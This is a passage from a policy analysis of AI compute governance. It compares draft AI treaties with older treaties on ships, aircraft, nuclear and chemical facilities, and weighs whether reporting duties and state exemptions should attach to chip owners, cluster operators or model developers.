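An online version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, sets the same FLOP limits but uses different institutions. An international agency, rather than American and Chinese inspectors, would review the runs, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days. The agency would not share what it learned with other states unless it found a violation. *Article VII* of this version also provides for different checks at sensitive clusters.

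The word "jurisdiction" leaves it unclear whether the UAE or the United States would have to report an OpenAI training run in Abu Dhabi. The draft would let only parties "own or operate AI chips" that could be dangerous without supervision, which would be a problem for G42's cluster in Buffalo if the UAE stayed out of the agreement. American authorities could supervise the Buffalo chips because they are in the United States, but their operator would belong to a company from a non-party country. Drafters could probably settle this by counting the Buffalo business as American.

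Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states are unlikely to adopt the draft as it stands. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence between governments.

### A ban on civilian and military models alike

An earlier draft treaty, built around a global compute cap, deals with military work more directly. It would require each state to prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, possessing or using AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards. States would also report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced chips.

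The ban applies to models as well as training runs, which would greatly affect the use of a machine like Venado. OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it used to train the models that Los Alamos runs, but it was almost certainly above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the laboratory would have to stop using them and delete its copies of the weights. Under the MIRI draft, it could keep running them if inspectors were satisfied that it wasn't training anything beyond the limits.

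The earlier draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which could undo the ban. Those operations make up little of a modern training run, so a developer could claim that its run used very few FLOP. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

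The accord commits the six companies by name, mostly because they develop AI models. Of these, Google, Meta and xAI also own large clusters, but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign. Most of the classified cloud business and the chips at Abilene therefore belong to companies outside the accord. The accord also does not limit what a government agency trains.

### The texts by point of attachment

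| Duties attach to | Text | Status | Would it cover an agency that trains a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, mainly on release in the EU | EU AI Act | In force | Only if it markets the model; separate rules cover systems it uses, except exclusively military or security ones |
| Developer, from the start of training | SB 53 | In force | Probably not |
| States, with stricter rules for public bodies and those acting for them | Council of Europe convention | Not in force at the end of 2025 | In principle, but mostly not for security, defence or early research |
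| Developer, and whoever acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Probably not |
| Seller of computing time | Customer-identification rule | Proposed in 2024, apparently never adopted | No, unless a foreign agency rented from a covered cloud firm |
| States, for clusters and training in their jurisdiction; operators may have to declare workloads | MIRI agreement | Draft | Yes |
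| States, for models above a compute cap, and for reports on hardware | Compute-cap treaty | Draft | Yes, civilian or military |
| Six named companies | White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No |

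## How do other treaties treat ships, aircraft and plants that serve both state and commerce?

States dealt with mixed use long before AI, and some of the texts on AI borrow their wording from older treaties. Navies hire merchant ships, governments charter airliners, power reactors can make material for weapons, and ordinary chemical plants make substances that can kill. The treaties on these subjects use different tests for what they cover.

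### Ships: use "for the time being"

Under Article 96 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), ships "owned or operated by a State and used only on government non-commercial service" are immune on the high seas from the jurisdiction of every state except the one whose flag they fly. For example, a foreign warship may board a merchant ship that it reasonably suspects of piracy, but not a ship with this immunity.

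Article 236 exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other government vessels from the convention's rules on marine pollution. The test for the other vessels is almost the same as in Article 96, except that their use must be governmental "for the time being". The state must still ensure that its vessels follow the rules "so far as is reasonable and practicable", without harming their operations. Article 96 is narrower, because it stops other states from enforcing the law against a ship but doesn't excuse the ship from obeying it. An AI treaty could follow Article 96 by exempting a secret cluster from foreign inspection but not from a limit on training.

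The test in Article 236 has three conditions. A state must own or operate the vessel, and either is enough. The vessel must do only government work, so a paying cargo would end the exemption. And what counts is its present use, so the same vessel can be exempt in March and covered in April. Applied to clusters, the test gives these results:

| Cluster | Does a state own or operate it? | Does it do only government work at present? | Exempt? |
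|---|---|---|---|
| Venado at Los Alamos | Yes, through a contractor | Apparently | Probably |
| Lux at Oak Ridge | Probably, through a contractor | No, companies can buy up to half of its time | Not while companies use it |
| Amazon's Top Secret regions | No, Amazon does both | Apparently | No |
| Planned data center at Fort Bliss | Probably not | No | No |

The result for Amazon would surprise the intelligence agencies, since Amazon's Top Secret regions probably hold more sensitive data than Lux does. An agency could change the result by running the hardware itself. In shipping, a government that hires a ship without a crew and supplies its own becomes the ship's operator, but it usually does not if the owner provides the crew. Renting from Amazon is more like hiring a ship with the owner's crew.

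A cluster that alternates between users would gain and lose the exemption as they changed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days on the whole of Lux. If DOE used the machine alone for the first 100 days and a company finished training the model in the remaining 45, only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall in the covered period. The run would therefore stay under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP unless the treaty also counted the exempt part. If DOE and the company used Lux at the same time, the whole machine would lose its exemption unless the drafters treated each partition as a separate ship.

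The ship test dates back to at least 1926, when a convention signed in Brussels distinguished ships in exclusively governmental service from state-owned merchant ships, based on their use when the legal claim arose. That same year, the US Supreme Court still relied on ownership, ruling that a cargo owner could not sue the *Pesaro*, a merchant ship belonging to the Italian government, over a consignment of artificial silk. American law later abandoned that approach.

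When Soviet-bloc governments joined the 1958 law of the sea conventions, several made reservations to preserve immunity for state-owned ships used for trade. Czechoslovakia claimed complete immunity on the high seas for government ships "operated for commercial purposes", and Bulgaria made a similar claim for government ships in foreign waters, according to the legal database i-law. These states owned their merchant fleets, so immunity based on ownership would have protected all their trade. The 1982 convention continued to base immunity on a ship's use and generally prohibited reservations.

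Courts have also applied a test of use when a government's motives were mixed. After the 1973 coup in Chile, Cuba ordered a state-owned ship to leave a Chilean port with part of its sugar cargo still on board. Cuba's reasons were political, but Britain's House of Lords refused Cuba immunity in 1981 because it had broken a commercial bargain. The case concerned immunity from lawsuits under English law, so it supports the general approach more than the exact wording of Article 96.

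The test is easier to apply to ships than to clusters. A ship usually makes one voyage at a time, and port officials can look at its cargo. A cluster may run hundreds of jobs in an hour, and its operator may not know what they are for. A ship's immunity matters most on the high seas, where no state has territory, while a cluster on land is already closed to foreign inspectors unless its host state lets them in.

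The wording varies even within the convention. Article 32, which deals with waters near the coast, refers to government ships "operated for non-commercial purposes", as quoted in the commentary *Immunities of warships and other government ships operated for non-commercial purposes*. It omits the word "only", which Article 236 includes. A drafter could therefore exempt a cluster that did mostly government work by copying Article 32, but not by copying Article 236.

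### Aircraft: use in three kinds of service

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 classes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft, which need permission to fly over another country. Many civil flights need no prior permission, so a government has a reason to present a sensitive flight as civil.

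The Paris Convention of 1919 defined state aircraft as military aircraft and those "exclusively employed in State service", as quoted in *Rendition Flights and International Air Law* (2008). It also treated any aircraft commanded by a person on military duty as military. After the First World War, the Allies wanted to ban German military aviation without banning airliners, and asked experts to separate the two by technical features. The experts said this was impossible but, under pressure, produced nine rules in 1922, based on features such as engine size, speed and useful load. Many civil aircraft soon had the same features, so governments dropped the rules. The *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), by staff of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes this history. A treaty that tried to identify military clusters by their chips would probably fail sooner, since armed forces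 and companies already buy the same chips.

ICAO's staff concluded in a study that an aircraft's status depends on how it is used. Ownership, registration and the type of operator matter only as evidence of use. The study lists eleven factors, including the cargo, the passengers, the crew, the secrecy of the flight and whether members of the public can buy a seat. It gives the factors no fixed weights, so two governments can disagree about the same flight.

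In two incidents in the 1980s, governments disagreed about whether an aircraft was civil or state. In October 1985, American aircraft forced an EgyptAir flight to land in Sicily because the US government believed it was carrying people connected with the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The pilot regarded the flight as a civil charter. The US government called it a state aircraft, citing its exclusively state purpose, the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy of the mission. Four months later, Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials. Israel argued that this was also a state aircraft, while Libya produced its civil registration papers. ICAO's Council condemned Israel, although several members doubted that the flight was civil.

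In both cases the government that intercepted the aircraft also had an interest in how it was classified, because the convention protects only civil aircraft. The dispute over CIA flights after 2001 was also about whether the aircraft were state or civil. The CIA moved prisoners on business jets that private companies owned and operated, often without the permission a state aircraft needs. In 2006, after most of the flights had ended, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on law, concluded that passing off a state flight as civil to avoid asking permission would break the Chicago Convention.

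The status of flights that mix civil and state uses remains unsettled. When ICAO's Council discussed how to classify aircraft in 1993, Canada thought classifying them by use was clear enough except for these mixed flights. Pakistan preferred to classify them by registration. Russia said it still called all of Aeroflot's planes "state" aircraft but treated them as civil because they flew civil missions. ICAO's staff suggested that the operator declare each flight's status in the flight plan, since it knows the most about the flight. The declaration would not bind the country being flown over, which could still decide the flight's status for itself.

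ICAO doesn't appear to have adopted the interpretation its staff proposed. The question was still on its Legal Committee's agenda in 2018, but it is missing from the later lists in ICAO's *Work Programme of the Organization in the Legal Field* (2022) and its 2025 paper of the same name. National and technical rules cover part of the question. An Australian law (Australian Government, 1960) identifies Australia's own state aircraft by whether they belong to its armed forces or have a military commander, and foreign ones by their use. For air traffic management, SKYbrary's *State Aircraft* (2022) counts a civil-registered aircraft as a state aircraft when it flies in military, customs or police service.

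Article 3 has therefore lasted more than eighty years without anyone settling how it applies to a flight that is partly civil and partly state. That may be tolerable in aviation, where such flights are unusual, but a shared cluster mixes civil and state work most of the time. The incentives also differ, because civil aircraft have more freedom to fly, which tempts governments to hide their role in a flight. If an AI treaty exempted state work, companies and agencies would both be tempted to exaggerate how much of a cluster's work was for the state.

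### Nuclear plants: following the uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to detect whether a state diverts nuclear material to weapons. The model text for states without nuclear weapons is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. It covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". It therefore applies equally to uranium held by a private utility and uranium held by a ministry.

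The state has to keep accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors take their own measurements to check whether any has gone missing between inventories. Inspectors can examine sensitive plans at the plant, so the state doesn't have to send copies to the agency. Small amounts, such as up to a kilogram of plutonium, can be exempt. These rules work largely because inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium.

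Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, most obviously fuel for submarines. According to the IAEA's text, the procedure works as follows:

- The state tells the agency about the activity. It makes clear that the material will not go into weapons and that the use won't break any promise to keep that material in peaceful use.
- The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will stop, and on reporting.
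- The state keeps the agency informed of the total amount and composition of the material outside safeguards.
- Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency must agree to the arrangement, but agreeing does not involve approving the military activity or learning classified details about it. A treaty on computing could copy much of this. A state might withdraw 10,000 chips for a year and report their number and type without saying what they would run. If each were as fast as an H100, the agency could work out that they might perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the year at 16-bit precision and 40% efficiency, or about twice that at 8-bit precision.

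But inspectors would learn little when the chips came back. If a submarine returns less uranium than expected, inspectors can ask why. Chips, however, look the same after a large training run as after a year of weather forecasts. The new weights would remain in the state's secret systems, so the rule would depend heavily on the state's promise.

No state appears to have completed a withdrawal under paragraph 14, so there is no record of how well it works. Australia could be among the first, since it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. A document that the IAEA circulated in 2025 summarises critics' argument that transferring weapon-grade uranium outside safeguards differs from anything the agency has handled and could damage confidence in the whole system. The dispute began years before any reactor arrived in Australia,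 so an untested exemption can cause mistrust even if nobody has abused it.

### The American exclusion and Watts Bar

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but doesn't require this of states that have them. The preamble to the UK's agreement with the IAEA repeats this distinction (UK government, 2018). The United States voluntarily offered access in 1967, partly because countries such as West Germany feared that inspections would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The US agreement, in force since 1980, excludes facilities associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The US government lists the eligible facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The US can remove any facility from the list.

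This exclusion lets the state decide how to treat plants with mixed uses. One classified activity might be enough to exclude an otherwise commercial plant. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let the United States take Lux or the Fort Bliss data center off the list after a single secret computing job. Other states accepted the nuclear exclusion because they already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and the inspections were not meant to limit its arsenal. They would have little reason to accept a similar exclusion in a treaty meant to limit American training runs.

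The Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee mixes civil and military uses more thoroughly than most shared clusters do. Its two reactors belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that sells electricity. Since 2003 the plant has also made tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the explosive power of nuclear weapons. TVA puts rods containing lithium into the reactor, where neutrons from the fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium. The NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, later extracts the tritium in South Carolina. Because one core produces electricity and weapons material at the same time, classifying the plant by its owner or its current use would not separate the civil part from the military part.

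The US government separates them through the fuel instead. Many suppliers of uranium and enrichment technology require a promise of peaceful use, and the obligation stays with the uranium through later processing and sale. The government has held that TVA cannot use such fuel in a reactor that is making tritium. TVA therefore needs uranium free of these obligations, which became harder to find after the last American enrichment plant of its generation closed in 2013. The Department of Energy has since diluted some of its highly enriched uranium to supply the reactors.

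The obligation has therefore had a real cost and changed where the fuel comes from, which is good evidence that the government takes it seriously. It is weaker evidence that the rule is clear, since in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a review of the US position on which uranium TVA could use. Companies can also exchange obligations between equal amounts of equivalent uranium, so an obligation applies to a quantity in the accounts more than to particular atoms. IAEA safeguards do not require anyone to count the tritium, which the agency does not define as nuclear material.

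An obligation of this kind could follow AI chips, much as American export licences already restrict how foreign buyers use them. It could also follow a model's weights, so that an agency could not fine-tune a model for weapons if its developer had supplied it for peaceful use. But weights are harder to account for than uranium. Uranium that leaves one account has to appear in another, whereas weights can be copied many times without changing the original, so the accounts would still balance after an unrecorded copy.

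### Chemical plants: purpose and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, exempts neither armed forces nor private companies. Each state must ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

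This definition can cover ordinary products. Factories use chlorine to make plastics and clean water, and it isn't on the convention's lists of chemicals that states must declare. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, still concluded that the Syrian air force had used chlorine as a weapon in 2018. Under the purpose test, they could treat the chlorine as a chemical weapon, but only after the attack. Routine inspections of declared plants would probably not have caught it.

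The Chemical Weapons Convention has different inspection routines for military and commercial sites. States had to declare their chemical weapons and the places that stored or made them. Inspectors checked the stocks and watched their destruction, usually staying at the destruction plants while the plants were running. The United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in July 2023. Commercial plants have to report their activities if they handle listed chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting plants that handle chemicals on the second of the convention's three lists, and normally stay no longer than 96 hours. For the third list, they give 120 hours' notice and stay about a day. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out roughly 240 industrial inspections a year.

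Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site, military or commercial. In 1984, the United States proposed short-notice inspections of sites that governments owned or controlled. Soviet negotiators objected that this would open nearly all of Soviet industry, because the state owned it, while private American firms could stay closed. The United States revised its draft two years later to address this objection. The final convention doesn't distinguish between public and private sites.

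Managed access made such broad inspections easier to accept. It developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, largely from practice inspections that Britain ran at its own military sites. Under the final text, the inspected state may remove secret papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether listed substances are present. It can also let inspectors choose a random sample of rooms to inspect. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

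Managed access has been tested less than its reputation suggests. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection, so most of the experience at sensitive military sites comes from exercises. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives states no such right. Companies have been able to protect trade secrets during routine inspections, but their sites are usually less sensitive than a weapons laboratory.

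Purpose would be a difficult test to apply to AI. A chemist can often tell whether a factory needs the amount of a chemical it holds, but a language model that summarises legal contracts can also summarise intelligence reports, and the training run may look the same for both. Some of the protective measures would also fail. Inspectors can still check most of the chemicals at a plant when its computers are logged off, but logging off the computers at a cluster would hide the activity they had come to check.

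### Which tests coped with mixed use

Of the tests these treaties used, ownership worked worst. It failed for Soviet merchant ships and again for Soviet factories, because the same rule affected countries with state-owned industry very differently from countries with private industry. That difference was enough to make the test fail, even without any suspicion of cheating. A treaty between the United States and China would start with a similar difference.

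Classifying objects by their use "for the time being" has lasted much longer, though mainly for objects that do one job at a time. The evidence from ships is stronger than the evidence from aircraft because courts have decided disputes over state-owned vessels, while ICAO left the equivalent question about aircraft open. Neither field offers much guidance on a machine that serves a government agency and a company at the same time.

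Watts Bar is the only one of these cases where one machine continuously served both civil and military production. A rule about inputs worked there for more than twenty years, but at a single plant and under a government that largely policed itself.

Rules based on jurisdiction or control have the broadest support, with 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention alone. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea uses a related rule for deep seabed mining, under which states are responsible for their own activities, for state enterprises, and for private companies that have their nationality or that they effectively control. A state that sponsors a miner can avoid liability for the miner's violations if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to make the miner comply. Under such rules, states don't have to classify a mixed site as public or private, but each state must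 still decide which company has to keep the records and admit inspectors.

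## Would a rule based on the owner or operator of the hardware work?

The owner and the operator of a cluster are natural candidates for keeping records and admitting inspectors, because moving 100,000 chips abroad would be slow and conspicuous. A developer can leave more easily by training its next model in another country.

### The case for registering owners

AI chips suit a register well because they are expensive, few companies make them, and they tend to stay in the rack where technicians first put them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year, or roughly five. According to the notes that If Anyone Builds It published with its draft treaty, sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably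 find sites with as few as 10,000.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips' serial numbers and owners, which the US Commerce Department would keep to enforce its export rules. Officials could pick a number at random and tell the owner to send that chip to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They would need a named person or company to receive the request. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from a country where it shouldn't be. The registry would also help track chips after resale. Nvidia and the server makers are not now liable for what a reseller does with their chips unless they know the reseller intends to divert them.

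Governments could also use a register of owners to check on operators. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments check cloud firms' declarations against reports of chip sales and transfers. A company that had bought 60,000 chips but declared clusters with only 40,000 would have to explain the difference.

Inspectors who count chips can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of the servers with serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking that the equipment runs and by testing the unique cryptographic key inside each chip. But an agency would almost certainly refuse to let a chip leave a Top Secret region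 for a test, so a treaty would need another method there.

### When a fund owns the chips

The owner listed in the register may be a company that has no role in running the chips. On January 7, 2026, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. The money would help the fund buy $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 GPUs, and lease it to a subsidiary of xAI, the company that trains the Grok models.

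State Street, the asset manager, says in its summary of the deal that a new special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold these assets, buys the chips from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years. Apollo led the $3.5 billion of debt, and Valor led the $1.9 billion of equity. Nvidia also invested in Valor's fund, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*.

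The special-purpose vehicle is therefore probably the legal owner. Its lease to xAI is triple net, which normally means the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes, so xAI probably runs the cluster as well as training on it. If a treaty required the owner to report training runs, the vehicle could add a reporting clause to the lease and pass on whatever xAI told it, but it would have little way to check that information.

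Ownership can also change without the chips moving. If the vehicle defaulted on its debts, the lenders could presumably take over or sell the equipment. An investor could also buy the vehicle itself without changing the name on the register. The company behind the tenant has already changed, because SpaceX acquired xAI and now guarantees the lease.

Such arrangements may become common. Fortune (2026) reported in August that planned deals would use special-purpose vehicles to borrow against computing power and lease it to Nvidia's clients. An anonymous source said the vehicles could issue tens of billions of dollars of debt at a time.

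An exemption for state-owned hardware would be easy to exploit through a lease like this. If a sovereign fund bought Valor's vehicle, xAI would train the same models on the same chips, but the whole cluster would fall outside the treaty. A rule that covered only private owners would also cover too much, because it would apply to Amazon's Top Secret regions and to an intelligence agency that leased its chips from a private fund, even if the agency's own staff ran every job.

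### Registering possession as well as title

Drafters could address much of this by registering whoever possesses the chips as well as whoever owns them. President Biden's revoked order on AI took a similar approach to large clusters. In aviation, Article 83 *bis* of the Chicago Convention allows the state where a leased aircraft is registered to transfer some of its safety duties, by agreement, to the state of the airline that leases it.

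The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would move many small clusters into larger data centers, so its register would need to list both the owner and the operator of the hardware. If it listed only the owner, an inspector could end up at an office with no chips.

Registering possession solves the problem of counting chips. A change of owner would alter one entry in the register, but not the serial numbers or the site. Possession can be unclear too, as at Abilene, where Crusoe runs the building and Oracle owns the equipment inside. The register could list both companies without counting any chip twice, because each chip has its own serial number.

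However, the company that possesses a cluster usually runs it too, so most of the useful duties under such a register would fall on the operator. The owner would only have to report purchases, sales and leases, and explain where the chips went if a tenant disappeared.

### Cloud firms as intermediaries

An operator can do far more than a distant owner about a training run in progress, because it schedules the jobs, bills by the chip-hour and can cut off a customer's access. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government use these powers by requiring cloud firms to know their largest customers, much as banks do. The firms would check a customer's company records, directors and ultimate owners, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. They would also report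 customers that matched a high-risk profile.

These duties would start at a FLOP threshold, which the cloud firm would calculate from chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer rents 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would trigger the warnings after about seven and twelve days, and reach the threshold after two weeks. If the customer had not passed the checks by then, the firm would cut off its access.

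Egan and Heim argue that the scheme gives a government finer control than export rules do, because a cloud firm can end remote access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. They also expect it to affect few customers. A run at the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, so most customers would stay far below it or go far above it.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea the following year. They give cloud firms four jobs: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers claim, and enforcing rules. For example, if a developer declared that it was training several small models rather than one large one, the firm would check this against its own data. Six cloud firms said in interviews that they often collect such data already to improve their services. Even if a customer rents bare servers, the firm controls the network and can disconnect them.

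Later proposals mostly add powers to this scheme. Under *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), cloud firms could refuse to serve unlicensed developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let regulators inspect the firms' customer records, usage logs and system settings. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the checks to inference, but also cites an objection that highly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through the cloud partly obsolete. The objection matters less for a treaty on training, because a developer must first train such a model on a cluster that somebody operates.

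Governments have hardly tried this kind of rule. The US Commerce Department appears never to have adopted its proposed rule for cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald still describe auditing the computing that cloud firms sell to each customer as a new method, and they rate its likely effectiveness as medium. There is some experience from banking, where American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. A $500,000 penalty for the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reporting and more evasion by customers.

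*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that customer checks by cloud firms conflict with privacy law. Heim and colleagues answer that privacy laws mainly protect individuals, while the customers being checked are a small number of large companies. That seems a good answer for checks on identity and chip-hours, but it would be a poor one if regulators also wanted to see training data, which may contain information about millions of people.

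### Operators with reasons not to report

An operator is most useful as a witness if it is independent of the developer, but often it isn't. Google trains models in its own data centers, and xAI probably operates the cluster that it leases. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud firm and a developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same company or close partners. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps direct inspections. These measures would help, but needing them means that the regulator could no longer rely on the operator to do the checking.

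A contractor that runs a government laboratory isn't fully independent either. UT-Battelle needs DOE to renew its contract to run Oak Ridge, so it would have little reason to contradict the department's account of a secret run. It could still keep records, including job logs, as well as a public agency could, and DOE could write the treaty's duties into the contract.

The contractor's private status is a bigger problem if the treaty exempts clusters that a government agency operates. The treaty would then cover Lux, because the contractor UT-Battelle runs it, but exempt a European supercomputer with a public operator. DOE could also make Lux exempt by employing UT-Battelle's staff directly as civil servants.

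Secrecy is harder to deal with. American law would normally forbid Amazon's cleared staff from telling a foreign inspector how an agency had used a Top Secret cluster. They could report to the US government instead, which could pass a total on to the inspector. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for commercial customers from allied countries, in which the cloud firm would report to the customer's own government, and that government would share some of the information with the United States. But in a classified region the customer is part of the government, so a rival state would be relying on the government's account of its own work.

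Congress could instead authorise Amazon to release a few agreed figures to the treaty's inspectors, such as the number of chips and the hours they ran. Other states would then have to believe that Amazon could resist pressure from its own government. Heim and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that companies can do this. Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work when the state directs them to, and in 2022 the United States used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

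### Encrypted jobs

Cloud providers increasingly offer confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to hide the customer's code and data from the operator. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, points out that governments could still require providers to access and disclose such data. This would break the providers' confidentiality promises to customers, and some providers have designed their systems so that they can't access the data.

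The usual reply is that the operator doesn't need to see the customer's data, because the bill records the hardware and hours used even when the data is encrypted. Heim and colleagues judge that falsifying those details would be very difficult or impossible. A customer could try to disguise training by using the chips less efficiently, but on a large run this would waste a lot of money.

The bill can rule out a large run on a small cluster, but it would be much less useful for checking an agency that kept 100,000 GPUs busy all year. Each run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about six days, so the bill would be consistent with sixty such runs in the year or with none.

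The operator would then have to work out which jobs were training. Researchers have built software that identifies AI jobs with 95% accuracy from data about the servers, but Heim and colleagues caution that it learned mostly from jobs the researchers ran themselves. Even if the software did as well on real jobs, an operator that used it to check 200 large ones would mislabel about ten. An intelligence agency would be well placed to try to fool such software, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who do.

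Confidential computing could eventually make checks easier by letting a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as the number of operations, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that such methods were still unproven in commercial use. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would combine special-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a separate data center that both sides had verified. Rival states might trust this scheme more, largely because the evidence would no longer depend on the operator's word.

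### Runs divided among operators

A developer could stay under a threshold applied to each operator by training for a while on one company's chips, saving the weights, and continuing on another's. Some bank customers similarly split large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 limit at which American banks must report them. Five operators that each supplied about 1,900 H100s for a month could together perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. Each operator would record only 40% of that threshold, too little to trigger even Egan and Heim's first warning.

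Heim and colleagues reply that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split a run among operators. If drafters set the threshold just above the largest existing models, the next generation would probably need about ten times as much computation. A developer would then have to find more than ten operators with enough capacity, which would be hard to do unnoticed. This argument is convincing for the largest commercial runs, but much less so if the treaty's threshold is well below the frontier, because many more companies could then supply a share of the run.

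Operators could also compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, though the authorities have approved of sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Two firms can use cryptographic methods to find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. A national regulator could add up the records from every cloud firm in the country.

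These methods would still miss some computing. Amazon could not put a secret customer on a shared list, and a national regulator would not normally receive logs from another country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud billing records also leave out machines that a developer runs on its own premises.

### Duties and exemptions

Arguments about owners and operators often merge two questions. One is who should carry a duty, such as registering chips or reporting a run. The other is whose status, public or private, should decide whether an exemption applies. To carry a duty, a company must be easy to find and have the necessary information or the power to act. A test for an exemption has to pick out the work that states have agreed to leave alone, and its result shouldn't change when the work stays the same. Tests based on a state owner or a state operator do badly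 at this:

| Change | Work on the chips | State-owner test | State-operator test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sovereign fund buys the vehicle that owns xAI's chips | Commercial training, as before | Becomes exempt | Stays covered |
| DOE hires UT-Battelle's staff as civil servants | The same mix of science and commercial jobs on Lux | No change | Becomes exempt |
| An agency moves a job from its own servers to Amazon's | Secret work, as before | Loses its exemption | Loses its exemption |

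The owner may be a good choice for duties that concern hardware. A fund can report that it has bought or sold chips even if it knows nothing about AI, and the report is equally useful whether the fund is private or belongs to a state. But ownership is a poor test for an exemption, because any state with enough money can buy the hardware and ownership doesn't show whether the work done on it is secret.

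The operator can take on heavier duties, such as keeping logs, reporting chip-hours and stopping a run. Whether the operator is a government or a company is perhaps a slightly better guide to secrecy than who owns the hardware, since a government that runs a cluster with its own staff often has a security reason for doing so. But the United States relies on companies to run many of its most secret machines, so exempting only government-run clusters would leave out much of the work the exemption was meant to protect.

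If the treaty separates the two questions, some duties can continue even where an exemption applies. Amazon could register the 100,000 GPUs it plans to install for classified work without describing any job, and UT-Battelle could keep logs of exempt runs on Lux. Agencies might object even to the register, but it would at least show other states how much computing the exemption could cover. The parties would still need a way to decide which jobs qualified for the exemption.

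## Would a rule based on the organisation that trains the model work better?

If a treaty bound the developer, a company that moved its next training run abroad would still have the same duties, as long as its home state had joined. EU and California laws already regulate AI companies in roughly this way, but most training by government agencies falls outside both laws.

### Why bind the developer

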